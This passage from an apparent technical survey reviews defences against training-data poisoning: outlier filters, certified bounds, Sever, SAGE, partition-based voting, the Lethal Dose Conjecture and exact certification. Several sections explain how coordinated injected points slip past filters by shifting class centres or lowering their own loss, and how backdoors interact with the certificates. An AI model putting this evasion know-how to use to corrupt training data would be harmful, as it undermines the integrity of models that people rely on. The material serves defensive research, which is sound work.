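Koh and colleagues tested five filters, all of which assume that injected points look different from clean ones:

| What the filter measures | What it discards |
|---|---|
| Distance to the class centre | Points far from the average of all examples with the same label |
| Position between the classes | Points far from their class centre along the line joining the two centres |
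| Nearest neighbours | Points far from the training examples closest to them |
| Training loss | Points that a first model, trained on all the data, fits badly |
| Main directions of variation | Points that lie far outside the few directions in which most of the data vary |

The loss filter works on the same principle as TRIM, the defence for regression. All five filters defeated earlier attacks that were not designed to evade them. Koh and colleagues then restricted their own attacks, including the KKT attack, to points that would pass the filters. With ε = 3%, the error rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, a set of film reviews that the model classifies as positive or negative.

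These attacks succeed largely because the injected points are close together. If the attacker's 124 Enron emails are near-copies of one another, each has 123 very close neighbours, more than almost any genuine email has, so the nearest-neighbour filter keeps them.

The injected points also change what the filter treats as normal. About 30% of the Enron emails, roughly 1,240, are spam. If the attacker's 124 emails are all labelled "spam", they make up 9% of that class and pull its centre 9% of the way toward their own. The loss filter has a similar weakness, because its first model has already trained on the injected emails. Fitting 124 copies of a strange email reduces the total training loss much more than fitting one. The copies can therefore end up with a lower loss than unusual genuine emails, which the filter then discards instead.

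Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation can make an attack more damaging, even though it discourages a model from adapting to a few odd points. A model with many weights can sometimes fit the injected points using weights that the clean data hardly need, and a large regularisation penalty prevents this.

For example, suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and its loss on each point is half the squared error. It trains on 1,000 clean points at (1, 0) with the label 1 and 30 injected points at (6, 1) with the label −1. Without a penalty, training sets w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −7, which fits every point, so the clean predictions stay at 1. With a penalty of 50 × (w₁² + w₂²) added to the total loss, the clean prediction would be 0.91 without the injected points, but it falls to 0.45 with them. A weight of −7 would now add too much to the loss, so training reduces w₁ to fit the injected points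 better.

### A bound on every attack that passes a filter

A filter that stops many attacks may still fail against a better attack. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore derived an upper bound on the damage any attack can do to a linear classifier when the filter accepts only points in a fixed feasible set.

The argument is the one behind Suya and colleagues' later bound for linear models, but it compares the trained model with any model θ, not just the clean one. The trained model's total loss can't be higher than θ's on the same data. On the injected points, θ can do no worse than its loss on the worst feasible point, counted once for each of them. Dividing by the number of clean examples gives

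clean loss after the attack ≤ θ's average clean loss + ε × θ's loss on the worst feasible point

The inequality holds for every θ, so the defender can search for the θ that gives the lowest bound. Suppose the clean model has an average loss of 0.05 but a loss of 5 on some feasible point. At ε = 3%, the bound is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20. A model with smaller weights might have an average loss of 0.08 and a loss of 2 on its worst point, which lowers the bound to 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14. With the hinge loss, no attack could then push the error above 14%.

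The search alternates between finding the feasible point on which the current model has the highest loss and adjusting the model to fit the clean data and that point a little better. The points it finds also form a usable attack. For a convex loss and a fixed filter, the loss this attack causes gets closer to the bound as the dataset grows, so the defender can tell how tight the bound is.

The guarantee requires the loss on new inputs to be close to the loss on the clean training data, which takes enough data and suitable regularisation. It also requires that the filter not remove clean examples the model needs. The bound isn't valid for a non-convex loss, such as a neural network's, because an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum.

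Steinhardt and colleagues first tested an idealised filter that knows the true centre of each class and applies the first two tests in the table of filters. They then let the filter estimate the centres from the poisoned data, as a real one would have to:

| Data | Clean error | Worst error found, true centres | Worst error found, estimated centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7, ε = 30% | 1% | 4% or less (bound: 7%) | 40% |
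| Dogs and fish, ε = 30% | 1% | 4% or less (bound: 10%) | 22% |
| IMDB reviews, ε = 3% | 12% | 23% | not tested |

When the filter uses the true class centres, even a very large attack budget barely raises the error on the two image datasets, while a tenth of that budget nearly doubles the error on the IMDB reviews. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of which have little to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. An attacker can combine those words in countless ways without moving a review far from its class centre. The bounds for IMDB were also much looser than those for the image datasets, so its true worst-case error may be well above 23%.

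Estimating the class centres from poisoned data removes most of the filter's protection when the poisoning ratio ε is 30%. The injected points pull a class centre toward themselves, which rotates the line between the two centres, and the filter then accepts points it would otherwise reject. At ratios of 5% or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still show that both image datasets were resilient.

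An assessor needs the clean data to compute the bound, so the method suits the design stage, when someone can try a filter on a dataset they trust. It can't certify a model already trained on data of unknown quality.

### Sever

An injected point can look ordinary and still have an unusual effect on training. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, proposed a defence that examines each example's gradient, which shows how the example pulls on the parameters:

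1. Train a model on all the data.
2. Compute the gradient of each example's loss at the trained parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most.
4. Score each example by how far its gradient extends in that direction, squared.
5. Discard the examples with the highest scores, retrain, and repeat.

To move a model far, a small group of points needs gradients that are large and point the same way. A filter based on gradient length alone can miss these points when the model has many parameters. Suppose it has 1,000, and each clean gradient varies with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A typical clean gradient then has a length of √1,000, or about 32, so injected gradients with a length of 10 pass the filter. But if those gradients all point the same way, each injected point scores about 100 in that direction, while a typical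 clean point scores about 1. At ε = 3%, the injected points raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 3.8, which lets the method find the direction.

If the clean gradients don't vary too much in any direction, Sever is guaranteed to return a model at which the gradient of the true loss is at most proportional to √ε. This limit doesn't grow with the number of parameters, unlike the limits for most simple filters, and it holds even if the attacker can remove clean points.

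Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on the Enron data with Koh and colleagues' attack, using 96 different settings. At ε = 1%, the worst error with Sever was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the alternatives and 3% without an attack. At ε = 3%, Sever's worst error rose to 13.5% because the first model classified some injected emails correctly, so their gradients were zero and Sever kept them. Sever could detect these emails only after it had removed the other injected emails. A third round of filtering brought the error down to 7.4% or less in the six problematic attacks.

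In these tests, the number of points to discard depended on the true ε, which a real defender would have to guess. In a test on predicting drug activity, most of the simpler filters led to a higher error than using no filter, because they discarded mainly clean data and left the injected points with more influence.

Against Gradient Canceling, a stronger attack that came later, Sever helps only partly. Lu and colleagues measured how many points of accuracy their small convolutional network lost on MNIST:

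| Injection ratio | Any pixel values | With Sever | Clipped images | With Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9.55 | 5.55 | 5.87 | 4.36 |
| 10% | 20.10 | 16.55 | 12.50 | 11.32 |
| 100% | 23.80 | 21.05 | 13.32 | 12.51 |

Sever prevented 42% of the loss at ε = 3% but only 12% at ε = 100%. The contrast was sharper for logistic regression, where Sever recovered about 10 of the 23 points lost at a ratio of 3% and only 4 of the 64 lost at 10%.

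The gradient equation suggests why. To hold the model at the attacker's target, the injected points' average gradient must be 1/ε times as large as the clean average, which is 33 times as large when ε is 3% and the same size when ε is 100%. An attacker who injects few points therefore needs conspicuous ones, while an attacker who injects many can use points that blend in. Clipping the injected images also makes them harder to detect, but the attacker still did more damage against Sever without clipping.

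### Cleaning from a few verified examples

Filters that estimate what is normal from poisoned data would work better with a reference that the attacker can't influence. Koh and colleagues point out that a defender with a large trusted dataset could train on that alone. Deciding how to use a small trusted dataset is harder.

Earlier defences of this kind needed between 100 and 10,000 verified clean images, according to Han and colleagues, but verification can fail. They cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images with altered pixels and correct labels. They also report that a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made one such detector perform worse than random selection.

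Their own method, SAGE, needs far fewer verified images, but some of them must be confirmed poisoned ones. For CIFAR-10 it uses 22: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images. A separate network, trained on a different dataset, converts every image into a list of 256 features so that similar images get similar lists. SAGE then compares each training image with the 22 verified ones. It averages the verified images' labels (1 for poisoned, 0 for clean), giving more weight to images more similar to the training image, and discards the training image if the result is at least 0.5. SAGE doesn't fit anything to the 22 images, so it can't overfit to them.

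Han and colleagues ran three targeted attacks, each with 500 poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average and cut the success rate of gradient matching from 75–100% to 5% or less. It discarded 770 to 1,000 images, between a third and a half of them clean. EPIC, an older defence that needs no verified images, cut gradient matching's success rate to 5–10% but discarded about 40% of the dataset.

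Accuracy after gradient matching was about 5 points lower with SAGE than with no defence. Losing 2% of the images is unlikely to explain this, because a nearest-neighbour filter that removed fewer than 250 images gave about the same accuracy as SAGE.

SAGE did less well in other tests. On TinyImageNet it detected only half the poisoned images, but this was enough to reduce the success rate of the bullseye polytope attack from 30% to 10%. It reduced the success rates of four backdoor attacks from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%.

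The choice of verified images also affects how many clean images SAGE wrongly discards. It discarded about 200 when Han and colleagues took the same number of verified clean images from each class, and 1,500 to 2,200 when they picked them at random.

The main practical obstacle is finding the two poisoned images. If annotators miss most of them, the defender probably needs some other sign of an attack first, such as evidence from a forensic investigation after an incident. SAGE is therefore better suited to cleaning up after a known attack than to screening data that nobody has reason to suspect. An attacker who knows about SAGE could also try to make the poisoned images less alike, but this would reduce the coordination that helps points pass other filters.

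### Splitting the data among many submodels

Partitioning limits how much of the system each training point can affect, so unlike filtering, it doesn't need to identify injected points. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate parts, trains one submodel on each, and combines their predictions on each new input by vote.

Suppose 1,000 submodels vote 600 to 400 for "dog" over "fish". Each submodel that the attacker switches from "dog" to "fish" shrinks the lead of 200 by two, so 100 switches tie the vote. Each injected point enters only one part of the data, so it can affect only one submodel. Changing the outcome therefore takes at least 100 injected points if ties go to "fish", and 101 if they go to "dog". This certificate applies to one input and holds whatever the injected points look like.

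The proof requires that adding a point never changes which part another point belongs to. Levine and Feizi therefore assign each example to a part based on its content, using the sum of an image's pixel values. If the defender assigned examples by position, with the first 60 in one part and the next 60 in another, one insertion at the top of the list could shift examples in every part. Levine and Feizi also fix the random seeds and sort the examples in each part, so that a submodel changes only if its data change. An attacker who alters an existing example can affect two submodels, because the altered version may land in a different part.

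On MNIST, at least half of the test images were certified to keep their predictions even if an attacker inserted any 500 points, about 0.8% of the training set. For the same share of test images, the certificate covered 20 points on a set of German traffic signs and nine points, or 0.018%, on CIFAR-10. Researchers usually test gradient matching attacks on CIFAR-10 with 500 images, far more than the certificate covers. Ten points would not necessarily succeed, though, because a certificate guarantees only a minimum level of robustness.

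The protection costs accuracy, since each submodel sees very little data. With 1,200 submodels, the 60,000 training images of MNIST come to 50 each. Lu and colleagues ran Gradient Canceling at ε = 0.8% against models with and without partitioning. The accuracies under attack here subtract each reported drop from the same system's clean accuracy:

| Model | No defence, clean | No defence, attacked | 1,200 submodels, clean | 1,200 submodels, attacked |
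|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 84.10% | 91.33% | 86.65% |
| Fully connected network | 98.04% | 95.79% | 94.65% | 93.36% |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 96.36% | 95.53% | 93.87% |

Partitioning reduced the drop in accuracy from the attack in all three cases, but only logistic regression was more accurate under attack with partitioning than without it. Both networks were more accurate under attack with no defence than with partitioning and no attack. With 3,000 submodels, the convolutional network's clean accuracy fell further, to 93.15%. For networks like these, partitioning makes sense only if the defender expects a much stronger attack than this one, or needs a guarantee for individual inputs.

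The certificates also extend to backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this requires a trigger that doesn't already fool a model trained on clean data. The voting rule is the same, but the defender counts the votes on an input that contains the trigger. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by using each training example in several submodels according to a fixed pattern. Each submodel then learns from more data, though an injected point also reaches more submodels.

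### How much poison any defence could tolerate

Partitioning fails when the submodels have too little data to be accurate. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, suggested that every defence faces the same obstacle. They conjectured that if the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples to classify a given input correctly, no defence with a training set of N examples can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor.

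For example, if N is 60,000 and n is 50, N/n is 1,200. Once 1,200 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 50 contains one of them on average, so any sample large enough to learn from is likely to be contaminated.

If the conjecture is true, partitioning is close to the best possible defence. With 1,200 submodels trained on 50 examples each, nearly all should classify the input correctly, so an attacker has to corrupt about half of them, which takes around 600 points. That is within a factor of two of N/n. The best way to improve the defence is then to find a learning method that needs fewer examples. Wang and colleagues did this with better data augmentation, which doubled the number of poisoned points that partitioning could tolerate on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on the traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy.

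The conjecture also implies that collecting more data of the same kind raises the number of points an attacker needs, but that number stays at about 1/n of the training set. Inputs that are harder to learn have a larger n, so an attacker needs fewer points to target them.

Wang and colleagues proved the relationship in a few simple settings. In one, a dataset contains m unrelated inputs and the learner can only memorise their labels. It needs about m examples to have a good chance of seeing any particular input, so n is about m. N/n is then the number of clean copies of that input, which the attacker has to roughly match, just as it took 51 injected points to outweigh 50 clean ones at a chosen input. They also proved it for a setting where each class follows a bell curve in many dimensions. The general statement remains a conjecture, and it assumes the attacker can remove clean examples as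 well as add new ones. An attacker who can only inject points may need somewhat more.

### Exact certificates for very small models

Partitioning replaces the developer's model with a vote among weaker ones. Certifying an ordinary training run is much harder, because every injected point can affect every later update. Earlier methods tracked a range of possible values for each parameter from one update to the next. These ranges contain every model an attack could produce, but also many that no attack could, and they widen as training continues.

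Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, avoid this by writing the attack, training and testing as one optimisation problem. Yes-or-no variables record which training examples the attacker changes, and equations describe each training update and the final model's predictions on the test set. A solver searches for the changes that cause the most errors, while lowering an upper limit on the number of errors any attack could cause. When the most errors found equals that limit, the attack that causes them is proven to be the worst possible. If the solver runs out of time first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate.

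So far this works only for tiny problems. Every model in the experiments was a single linear layer with at most ten input features, trained on 80 to 320 examples. On a two-dimensional dataset of 100 points, the solver could find the worst attack and prove it was the worst within an hour only if the attacker changed at most five labels. Even on these small datasets, the earlier range-tracking methods couldn't guarantee a single correct test prediction.

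Costa and colleagues never closed the gap for logistic regression within the same time limit, but their datasets were mostly larger, and they studied a model trained to its minimum loss. Sosnin and colleagues encode a short, fixed series of updates, with only 16 in one run on 80 measurements of iris flowers.

The attackers in these tests change or replace existing examples but don't add new ones. The certificates also apply only to one random seed and one order of the training data. If the developer retrains with a different seed, they have to run the solver again.
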